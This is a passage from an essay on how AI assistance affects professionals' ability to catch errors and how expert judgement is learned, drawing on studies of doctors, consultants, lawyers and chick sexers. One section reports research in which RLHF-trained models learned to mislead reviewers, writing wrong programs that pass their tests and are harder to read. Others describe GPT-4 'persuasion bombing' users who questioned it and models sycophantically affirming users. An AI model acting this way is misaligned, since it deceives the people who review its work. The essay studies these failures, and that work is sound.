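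On 48 occasions the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. The doctors had to judge whether each source that CORA cited supported its answer. They kept their own right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These doctors had looked at the citations, as the lawyers in Charlotin's database should have done, and the citations had seemed to support CORA's answer.

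The numbers are small, and the experimenters did not control how the doctors viewed a source, so wrong answers with apparently supportive sources may also have been more plausible in other ways. CORA's answers in this experiment came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model well behind the best of 2026. A better system would make fewer errors, but the experiment does not show whether doctors would be any better at spotting the ones that remained.

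Pathologists have resisted wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice moved an expert's estimate from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. Good advice moved an estimate from the wrong side to the right side only 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

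In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%, and gained it more often than that. The figure is low partly because the AI made a wrong prediction in only 120 observations. The researchers counted 12 in which a pathologist did worse by adopting the error, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. A hospital that wants to know how its staff would cope if the AI made more errors needs the 10% figure.

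### Errors where a person would not make them

A supervisor who has trained twenty junior consultants knows roughly where juniors go wrong. If the difficult financial model is right, she probably won't check whether the junior read the interview notes, because she assumes anyone who could build the model would have read them. That assumption can fail with AI systems, because an AI system can do one task well and fail at another that seems equally difficult to a person. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* calls this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged technological frontier".

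The experiment behind the phrase was run in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), with 758 consultants and GPT-4, then the most capable model. About half of them developed ideas for a new shoe, and those with GPT-4 did considerably better and faster. The other 373 had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The interviews contained details that changed the answer, though the spreadsheet seemed sufficient on its own. The experimenters had tested the task to make sure GPT-4 would get it wrong when given the material and the instructions.

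| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and a guide to using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants were working in their own field on a task like the ones BCG uses in job interviews. The guide to using GPT-4 seems to have made their results even worse, although the difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Both groups also spent less time on the problem, so some consultants may have had less chance to notice the clue in the interviews.

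Graders who did not know the right recommendation scored each argument for coherence and persuasiveness. AI raised the scores of both right and wrong recommendations. Without AI, right recommendations averaged 6.0 and wrong ones averaged 5.3. AI added about one and a half points to the wrong ones, bringing them to roughly 7. A partner who used the quality of the argument to choose between a right recommendation written without AI and a wrong one written with it would usually have picked the wrong one.

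The experimenters chose a task on which GPT-4 would fail, so the result does not show how often consultants meet such tasks. Models have also improved greatly since 2023, and a current one might well detect the clue in the interviews. Failures would then occur elsewhere, and reviewers would have to relearn where to look for them.

The BCG task also can't show how much of the harm came from good writing, because GPT-4 changed both the consultants' arguments and their wording. To isolate the effect of the writing, an experimenter has to vary the fluency and keep the content constant. Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) presented such a design in *Eclipsing Expertise* at AMCIS, an information systems conference. Experts receive the same AI analysis, including a logical error, in more or less polished language. The researchers expect polish to make the error harder to detect, but so far they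 have published only the design.

### Training on what reviewers approve

Developers often train AI models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If raters can't see certain errors, training gives the model no incentive to avoid them. It may even favour answers whose errors raters tend to miss.

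Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often reviewers accepted a model's wrong answers before and after it was trained with human feedback. In one task, 35 people experienced in careful reading had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements.

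RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers approved more of their output. Reviewers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers about the passages before RLHF and 65.1% after it when training used one method of scoring answers. With another method, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programming students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the rise.

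The reviewers' methods stopped working on the trained model's programs. In a pilot study, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed a reviewer's first test, but afterward they could pass all of the reviewer's tests. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers looked for first. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate, and reviewers accepted its errors far less often.

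These models were small even by 2024 standards, and a reviewer with an afternoon would catch more flaws than a reviewer with ten minutes. The figures are not an estimate for current systems, but later research suggests that people's approval is still a poor guide to quality. Requarth describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the agreeable answers more and often described the models behind those answers as objective or fair.

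### Asking the machine whether it is sure

A reviewer who doubts an AI system's work can question the system about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which clothing brand a fictional company should invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of them requests for clarification or justification. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 tended to produce more supporting statistics. When they persisted, it apologised, complimented them and promised to be transparent, but stuck to its conclusion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

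The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used a model from 2023. He also doubts that the task had a correct answer, and says that a business student might defend her approach against a professor in the same way. If he is right about the task, GPT-4's persistence may not have been a fault. By contrast, in a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found that AMIE, a medical system from Google, corrected itself when they asked about a statement it had made up.

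When a reviewer questions a model's answer, she can't reliably tell whether the answer is sound from whether the model defends it or backs down. Models readily agree with their users, so a model may retract a sound answer as soon as she objects. It may also defend an unsound answer as firmly as a sound one. Its reply helps her only if it points to something she can check herself, such as a clause or a page of the interview notes.

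### How far expertise protects

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that offers the clearest comparison of novices and experts. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

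| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled readers' chance of rating a mammogram correctly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced readers were wrong in more than half of these cases. The set-up was harsh, because a hospital would soon stop using a product that erred on 12 of 40 mammograms, and the ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged undeserved trust. The experiment measures how people respond to wrong advice they have been led to trust, not how often hospitals misread mammograms.

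Other evidence suggests that expertise helps but isn't a reliable safeguard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than their seniors do, and that people defer more when the output is harder to verify. In the AMIE trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the system's responses. When they worked with the system, they identified most of these fabrications and made fewer errors overall than without it. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, which a cardiologist with the patient's file can notice. The 6.5% figure includes only fabrications the cardiologists reported, so it may leave out any they missed.

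However, Requarth cites an older study of 50 professional mammography readers who used software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers with its help. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but a very good reader has more to lose by following a mediocre aid. Knowing about AI doesn't seem to substitute for knowing the subject. In another study Requarth describes, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test, and those who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging how well they had done.

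The fourth premise therefore needs a slight change. The errors are hardest for untrained people to see, but many are hard for everybody, and expertise protects best when the expert has formed her own view of what the answer should be. The mammogram experiment also suggests why an employer might not notice that protection until it was needed. When the suggestions were right, the least experienced radiologists scored within three percentage points of the most experienced, so a hospital that judged its staff on those mammograms would see little reason to pay for the extra experience.

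## How professional judgement is acquired, and whether it can be taught faster

In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions. The argument's fifth premise is that judgement like theirs takes long practice to acquire, and that the people who have it cannot simply pass it on. If this is true, a profession that stops training reviewers will need many years to replace them. The loss would matter much less if a good course could teach the same judgement in a few weeks.

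### Recognising patterns

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon tested a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, then tried to rebuild it from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

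So the master did not have a better memory in general. In a real position he recognised groups of pieces that he had met many times, such as a castled king behind three pawns, and he could remember a whole group about as easily as the beginner remembered one piece. (Later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, where a few familiar groups turn up by chance.)

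Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them, according to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had found that fire company commanders also relied on recognising patterns. They usually thought of only one plan, because the fire resembled others they had seen, rather than comparing two as he had expected. They then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If they noticed a fault that they couldn't easily repair, they moved on to the next most plausible plan.

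An experienced lawyer may read a contract in much the same way. One clause looks wrong to her, and she stops to work out why, without comparing the contract with every other one the parties could have signed.

### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

Experts often can't list the patterns they recognise, so beginners have no list to study. Michael Polanyi, who described wine-tasters learning by tasting beside a master, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that a person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to say how.

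Harry Collins found the same difficulty in physics laboratories when he studied scientists trying to copy a new kind of gas laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The design was in print, but Collins found nobody who had made the laser work from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Talking to a go-between who had not built one was not enough, and some scientists failed even after long contact with a successful builder.

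Part of the trouble was that the builders did not know everything they were doing right. One electrical lead had to be short. Some early builders had kept it short because of how they arranged their equipment, without knowing that its length mattered. A visitor who copied the arrangement would have got this right by accident, but a circuit diagram does not show how long a wire should be.

Collins was studying production, and his scientists could tell whether they had acquired the missing knowledge by switching the laser on and seeing whether it worked. A junior lawyer who has missed something in a contract gets no such signal.

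In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins separated several reasons why knowledge goes unspoken. Sometimes people could put it into words but have never tried, or don't realise that anyone needs to hear it. The length of the lead was knowledge of this kind, because anyone could write it down once somebody had noticed that it mattered. Other knowledge depends on the body, like balancing on a bicycle, or on living among other people and keeping up with their habits, like riding that bicycle through city traffic. A lawyer's sense of what a court will consider reasonable is probably of this last kind.

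### A junior lawyer's corrected draft

Suppose a first-year lawyer drafts a contract for a chain of bakeries to buy £60,000 of flour a year from a mill. She starts from one of her firm's templates and spends two hours on it, mostly on the delivery schedule. She worries about a clumsy sentence about pallets. The template limits the mill's liability to the price paid over the previous twelve months, which seems fair to her because the mill would never have to pay more than it had earned.

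Her supervisor ignores the pallets and circles the limit on liability. He asks what would happen if a flour delivery contained bits of metal. She phones the client and learns that recalling the bread from every shop would cost about £900,000. Somebody at the firm had written the template for sellers. She raises the limit to £1 million and takes the draft back. He asks whether the mill is insured for that much, because a promise to pay £1 million is worth little from a company that doesn't have the money, so she phones the client again.

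She has learned to be suspicious of a limit tied to the price when the goods are cheap and a fault in them would be expensive. She may notice the same thing next year in a contract for valves or software. She has also learned that a draft can seem fine to her when it isn't, and that the sentence about pallets didn't matter, which is difficult to learn from a textbook that gives every clause its own chapter.

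If her supervisor had typed in the new figure without comment, she would have learned much less. His questions made her work out what the client stood to lose, and she had her own answer to compare with his. She might have learned as much by reviewing a colleague's draft with the same fault, provided she committed to an opinion before hearing her supervisor's.

In *The apprenticeship gap*, Solomon describes junior investment analysts learning in a similar way, by rebuilding models, reconciling figures that disagreed, and watching convincing arguments fail when a senior colleague questioned them. Supervisors also used to be able to tell from a muddled draft where a junior was struggling and what to explain. Solomon draws on more than thirty years in the industry but offers no data.

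The junior lawyer's work will change as her supervisor comes to trust her. Next year he may let her negotiate the limit on liability herself, and the year after she may decide whether the client should accept a lower limit in return for cheaper flour. In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger called this kind of progress *legitimate peripheral participation*. Newcomers do real but minor work at the edge of a group of practitioners, and take on more over time.

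One of Lave and Wenger's examples came from Lave's research on tailors in Liberia. Apprentices began with hems and buttons, then learned to sew the garment together, and only later learned to cut the cloth, although a tailor has to cut first. A crooked hem is easy to repair, while a bad cut can ruin the cloth. By the time an apprentice started cutting, he had handled many nearly finished garments and knew how each piece had to fit into the finished garment. The example shows that long apprenticeship can work. But Lave and Wenger did not compare these apprentices with people who had learned some other way, so their research can't establish how much of the time was necessary.

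### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman and Klein started from opposite views of intuition. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. Klein had spent his career admiring firefighters and other people whose intuition worked. The two expected to disagree, but found that they accepted the same two conditions for skilled intuition.

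The first condition for acquiring professional judgement is a regular environment, in which observable cues have a stable relationship with what happens next. A burning building often gives some sign that it will collapse, but probably no public information reliably predicts the price of a share, because traders would already have acted on it. The second is an opportunity to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who suspects that a baby has an infection will soon find out whether she was right.

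People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he examined patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself.

Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are uneven in this way, and that they have trouble telling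 where their skill ends. People feel confident when the information in front of them fits together, which it often does even when it is flimsy.

A contract lawyer only partly meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. Courts interpret many clauses in fairly predictable ways, but most contracts never reach a court, so she may wait years to learn that a clause was bad, or never learn it. Her supervisor's corrections are a quick substitute, but they are only as good as his judgement, and he may pass on a mistaken habit he picked up from his own supervisor. These conditions are for rapid intuition, so they are less strict for work she can do slowly, with time to look up cases and ask a colleague.

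### Doctors with more years in practice

Studies of doctors suggest that practice does not reliably improve judgement. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, gathered 59 articles that compared doctors by age or years in practice, and most of the articles suggested that doctors get worse with time. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), covered research published between June 2004 and November 2020 and found more mixed results.

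| Effect of more experience | 2005 review (62 evaluations) | 2021 review (63 evaluations) |
|---|---|---|
| Better on some or all measures | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| No association | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) | Not listed separately |
| Worse on some or all measures | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |

Most of the evaluations in the 2005 review measured what doctors knew or whether they followed recommended practice. Younger doctors or recent graduates did better in all twelve evaluations of knowledge. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely to know which heart attack treatments improve survival, and less likely to believe in giving lidocaine preventively, which research had discredited. Only seven measured what happened to patients. The strongest covered 39,007 patients with heart attacks and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated,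 with a standard error of 0.27%.

Choudhry and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that doctors learn their methods during training and do not always update them. A doctor can have excellent judgement about a patient and still prescribe a drug that has gone out of favour. They added that experienced doctors might be better at diagnosis or have better clinical judgement in complex cases, but that nobody had rigorously assessed this. The review therefore provides little evidence about professional judgement in the sense used here.

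Like the study of journal reviewers, both reviews compared only people who were already qualified. Neither examined what would happen if doctors skipped medical school or supervised training. In one study of 454 physicians, those with 6 to 15 years in practice gave more appropriate care than colleagues with fewer or more years.

The 2021 review found that experience was associated with safer care, particularly in surgery. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since a surgeon who cuts in the wrong place often finds out at once, while a family doctor may never hear that a patient's tumour was visible two years earlier. Together, the two reviews undermine the idea that judgement keeps improving just because a professional stays in the job, but they don't show that anyone can acquire judgement without practice.

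### Hours of practice and performance

Anders Ericsson and two colleagues introduced the term *deliberate practice* in 1993. They found that the best violinists at a music academy had practised for more than 10,000 hours by the age of 20, compared with about 7,800 hours for good violinists and 4,600 for the least accomplished group. Ericsson argued that differences in this kind of practice largely explain differences in expert performance.

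*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested that claim by combining 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants. Differences in practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. These percentages are squared correlations, so a correlation of 0.5 would appear as 25%.

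The low figure for professions is weak evidence against the view that judgement comes from practice, because it rests on only seven results and 321 people. The jobs were computer programming, flying military aircraft, refereeing football and selling insurance, with no lawyers or doctors included. The correlation was 0.05, but given the uncertainty, the true value could plausibly be as high as about 0.25, which would explain 6% of the variance.

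The calculation also measures differences between people, and many professionals have similar training. If every pilot in a study had flown 2,000 hours, hours of flying would explain none of the differences between them, even though pilots need practice to fly well. Experiments that train some people and compare them with an untrained group would have been a better test of whether practice works, but Macnamara and colleagues left them out.

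Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that most of the activities in the analysis were not deliberate practice. In the original definition, a qualified teacher identifies something a particular student needs to improve and sets a repeatable exercise that gives immediate feedback. Ericsson and Harwell call simply doing one's job "naïve practice". When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after they corrected for errors in measuring practice and performance. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* also argues that the analyses did not account for whether a teacher had fitted the practice to the individual. Macnamara and her colleagues published a corrigendum in 2018, and Ericsson and Harwell give their overall figure as 14%, up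 from 12% in the original article.

The strict definition of deliberate practice makes the idea easier to defend but less useful for most professions, where few people have a teacher who sets them exercises every week. The junior lawyer came close to deliberate practice when her supervisor circled a clause and made her rewrite it. Most of her week is naïve practice, and neither side in this dispute has shown that it improves her judgement much.

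Macnamara and her colleagues found that practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. This result supports Kahneman and Klein, and suggests that more practice makes less difference when the next case may not resemble the last.

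### One minute of instruction in sexing chicks

Egg producers want to get rid of male chicks as early as possible because males eat feed and never lay. A professional chick sexer can sort about 1,000 day-old chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for half a second. Horsey (2002) recounts in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers say they often have no idea how they decide. If tacit knowledge could never pass quickly from one person to another, we would expect to see that in a skill like chick sexing.

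Irving Biederman had looked at a set of photographs of chicks' genitals, on and off, for almost twenty years without working out how to tell the males from the females. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), he and Margaret Shiffrar interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Carlson circled a small structure called the bead. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bead was usually rounded outwards in males and flat or pointed in females.

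They put this rule on a single sheet with four simple drawings. Thirty-six students and academics who knew nothing about chicks first judged 18 of the photographs by intuition. Half of them then spent about a minute with the sheet, and everyone judged the photographs again in a different order. Five professionals, who averaged 24 years in the job, judged the same photographs. Most showed rare or difficult types, so Biederman and Shiffrar also estimated how each group would have done if the types had appeared as often as they do in ordinary flocks.

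| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Estimate for an ordinary mix of chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who had not seen the sheet got slightly worse on their second attempt. Those who had seen it also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it.

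The professionals were at some disadvantage because they were used to live birds, which they could press gently when unsure to watch the bead change shape. Accuracy of almost 90% is also too low for the job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid its sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to sex 35 of every 36 chicks correctly to break even. Sexers said they reached 95% accuracy after about two and a half months but needed between two and six years to reach their best, and spent much of that time learning very rare types.

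Even so, the experiment counts heavily against the claim that experts can't pass on what they know. The professionals had trained without such drawings, by sorting live birds while an expert checked them. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would have shortened the later years of learning as well. But Biederman could not find the rule in the photographs by himself. Carlson, who had 50 years of practice, had to show him where to look.

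### Nurses and pilots

Researchers have also used interviews to draw out medical knowledge. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. When the interviewers stopped asking for general rules and went through particular cases with the nurses, they collected a range of warning signs, some of which had not appeared in medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a nurse who relied on her training with adults could have been falsely reassured.

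The researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme, which spread widely. Kahneman and Klein give no figures for how much the new nurses improved at detecting infections, so the programme shows only that researchers could write down much of this knowledge.

In *Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training* (1994), Philip Kellman and Mary Kaiser tried to teach recognition without stating any rules. Learners used a computer program that displayed an aircraft's instrument panel, and they had to identify as quickly as possible what the aircraft was doing, such as climbing while turning. They got immediate feedback, then saw another panel. After an hour or two, people who had never flown could read the panels faster than pilots with about 1,000 hours of flying could before using the program, and just as accurately. Pilots who trained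 with the program cut their response times by about 60%.

The pilots' improvement is surprising, since they had been reading instruments for years. But a pilot flying straight and level sees nearly the same panel for most of the journey, so an hour in the air may contain only a few changes worth noticing. The program could show more distinct situations in an hour than a routine flight would. It did not teach anyone to fly or require them to decide how to respond to the instruments.

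### Learning by comparing finished work

A contract has no visible feature that shows its quality, so teachers of writing, design and business have tried asking students to compare whole pieces of work. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (1999), Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner gave management students two short negotiation cases that used the same strategy. Some students compared the cases, while others studied them one at a time. In a later negotiation, those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy. Comparison probably helped because the cases differed in their details and shared only the strategy.

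Kwangsu Cho and Charles MacArthur tested whether judging work teaches more than reading it. In *Learning by Reviewing* (2011), they randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to review other students' physics reports, to read the reports without reviewing them, or to do neither. The reviewers then wrote better reports than either of the other groups. In *Learning by Evaluating* (2022), Scott Bartholomew and colleagues tested a shorter exercise with about 550 students in an introductory design course. Half the students spent 20 minutes looking at pairs of statements by earlier students and choosing the better of each pair. They then wrote better statements than students who had not made the comparisons.

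These results suggest that practice in assessment can improve production, which is the reverse of the usual order in an apprenticeship. But all three experiments measured what the students did or wrote afterwards, not whether they had become better at finding faults in other people's work.

Sara Schroter and colleagues tested this with professionals in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008). They planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers, one after another, to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Between the first and second papers, some reviewers attended a training workshop, others received a self-teaching package, and a control group had no training. On average the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training made only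 a small difference.

The BMJ reviewers improved far less than the novices who gained about 24 points after a minute with the chick-sexing sheet. The reviewers were already qualified, and a short course might do more for beginners. They also got nothing like Kellman and Kaiser's long series of examples with an immediate answer to each, so someone who believes in fast training could fairly reply that the reviewers never received it.

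### Why fast training works best where the answers are known

A program can correct a learner hundreds of times in an hour only if somebody already knows the right answer to every example. This is easy to arrange for chicks and instrument panels, because a hatchery can open up a doubtful chick and look at its sex organs, and an engineer can calculate what an aircraft is doing from its instruments. In both tasks, the learner also chooses from a short list of answers, and everything she needs is in the picture. The fault in the bakery contract, however, depended partly on facts outside the document. The lawyer had to phone the client to learn what a recall would cost, and the same contract might have been fine for a different client.

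Researchers also need known answers to measure whether the training worked. Published successes would therefore cluster in tasks with known answers even if other kinds of judgement were equally teachable. A three-month course in judging business strategies might be excellent, for example, but its effectiveness would be very hard to prove.

Teachers can create exercises with known answers where real work doesn't provide them. Schroter and her colleagues did this by planting errors in papers, and a law firm could do the same with contracts. A junior lawyer could then review 50 flawed contracts in a month and hear about each fault within minutes, whereas ordinary work might not show her 50 serious faults in several years. Solomon suggests that investment firms use ambiguous cases, and exercises in which an AI system produces a plausible but incomplete answer. Analysts would have to defend their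 reasoning and say what evidence would change their minds.

The method has limits. Teachers can plant only the faults they know about, so the junior learns to find faults that her teachers can already find. She also learns to expect a fault in every document, but not every real document has one, and the baggage and breast screening experiments showed that people are worse at spotting what they rarely see. No trial has yet followed people from such a course into real work to see whether they review contracts better.

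Kahneman and Klein recommend the *premortem*, a procedure that a beginner can use straight away. A team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster, and each person spends two minutes writing down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. The junior lawyer could have asked herself how the flour contract had ruined the bakery. She might well have thought of contaminated flour, which takes more imagination than legal training, but she would have been less likely to think of the mill's insurance.

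The fifth premise is therefore too strong if it covers everything an expert knows. A beginner can sometimes learn in an hour to recognise known categories from visible signs, once somebody has identified the signs. Nobody has shown the same for judgements that depend on a particular client or on noticing what a document leaves out, though few people have tried.

### How much the drudgery taught

*How AI Lets Us Enjoy Our Professions Again*, an essay on a personal blog, disputes the idea, common among people who worry about junior staff, that routine work was teaching them something. Its example is a junior data scientist who spends eight hours a day writing database queries. Six or seven of those hours go on typing, looking up syntax and finding missing brackets. She learns in the remaining hour or two, when she stares at a figure and thinks it can't be right. If a machine wrote the queries,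 she could spend the whole day asking why sales had doubled on one kind of phone and not on another. The essay makes an exception for surgeons and carpenters, who learn through their hands.

The division of her day is the blogger's own observation, with no data behind it, but the general point is plausible. The chick sexers handled enormous numbers of ordinary birds to see a few rare ones, and the pilots sat through many uneventful hours. Lave and Wenger also give an example of drudgery that taught very little. Some apprentice butchers in American supermarkets spent their time wrapping meat because that was where they were most valuable to the store. In one store, they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting from the wrapping machine.

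It is harder to say which hours a junior could skip. A figure looks wrong to the data scientist because she has seen it in ordinary weeks. If she wrote the query, she may also remember that it counts a customer twice when he uses two devices. The essay accepts that she must be able to read the query and trace the data back to its source, and people mostly learn to read code by writing some. She also can't arrange to be present only for the useful hour, because she doesn't know when the odd figure will turn up.

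Solomon does not want to keep the drudgery, but she wants firms to recover "deliberately what the drudgery happened to teach". She and the blogger agree on more than their titles suggest. Both think juniors learn by questioning results, and neither thinks anyone should do tedious work, such as repairing spreadsheets at midnight, to build character. But the blogger expects the learning to continue if juniors use the free time well, while Solomon expects it to stop unless somebody organises it.

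In the bakery example, the junior lawyer probably learned very little from the two hours with the template and most from the few minutes with her supervisor. But the firm could charge the client for the draft, which helped pay for the supervisor's time. If clients stop paying for drafts, the firm will need another reason to have the supervisor spend that time with her.

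## What happens to judgement when AI does the producing

A law firm that buys an AI drafting tool can see within weeks whether its drafts have improved, but it can only find out whether its lawyers have improved by testing them without the tool, which few firms have a reason to do. The third premise of the argument is that AI systems supply the work without the learning that used to come with it. If that is right, people who have worked with AI should do worse without it than colleagues who did the same work by hand. A person's *unaided performance* is what she can do without the AI system. Some researchers have found that working with AI harms people's unaided performance and others that it improves it, but only a few have tested both how well people produce work and how well they assess it.

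### A three-month trial with patent lawyers

The trial that David Autor registered in 2025 tested both. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms that regularly draft patents for Google. According to a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 90 of the lawyers to use an AI writing tool and 43 to work without one, keeping the mix of experience similar within each firm.

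The tool was InFlow, an unreleased program from Google Labs. It could rewrite a passage, add text to fit a chosen spot, comment on a draft from the point of view of an editor or a specialist, and look for inconsistencies. The comparison group used only their usual legal software.

About ten days in, all the lawyers drafted part of a patent application for an imaginary invention, working from the inventor's notes and drawings. They wrote a description of the invention and five to seven dependent claims, which add detail to a main claim. After about 90 days they did the same for a harder invention. The AI group could use InFlow both times.

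The lawyers then did a reviewing task in which none of them could use AI. Each received a fictitious application that AI had generated, full of errors of substance and style. They had to correct it and comment on its strengths and weaknesses. Patent lawyers look out for what they call "patent profanity", words such as "must" and "essential" that can narrow a patent unnecessarily, as "red clay" narrowed the claim for the cup.

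Six attorneys from a separate firm graded the submissions, two to each. Without knowing who had used AI, they scored each submission from 1 to 5 for enforceability, accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", which means keeping the claims broad and flexible. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.59, so even specialists disagreed a good deal about quality.

| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (AI group / comparison group) | AI group's scores relative to the comparison group |
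|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | AI group | 70 / 35 | 0.34 SD higher |
| Drafting, day 90 | AI group | 67 / 31 | 0.38 SD higher |
| Reviewing, day 90 | Nobody | 62 / 29 | Seniors 0.45 SD higher, juniors no higher on average |

A standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.34 SD moves a lawyer from the middle of the comparison group to about its 63rd percentile, a gain of 0.38 SD to about the 65th, and a gain of 0.45 SD to about the 67th. These gains are useful but not enormous. If someone picked one senior lawyer from each group at random, the one who had used AI would have the better review about 62 times in 100.

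Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors in drafting. Their reviews were no better on average, but their scores were more spread out, which Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes as a split into more strong scores and more low ones. A partner who saw only the drafts would think the juniors were catching up. Autor told Fortune that AI is a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

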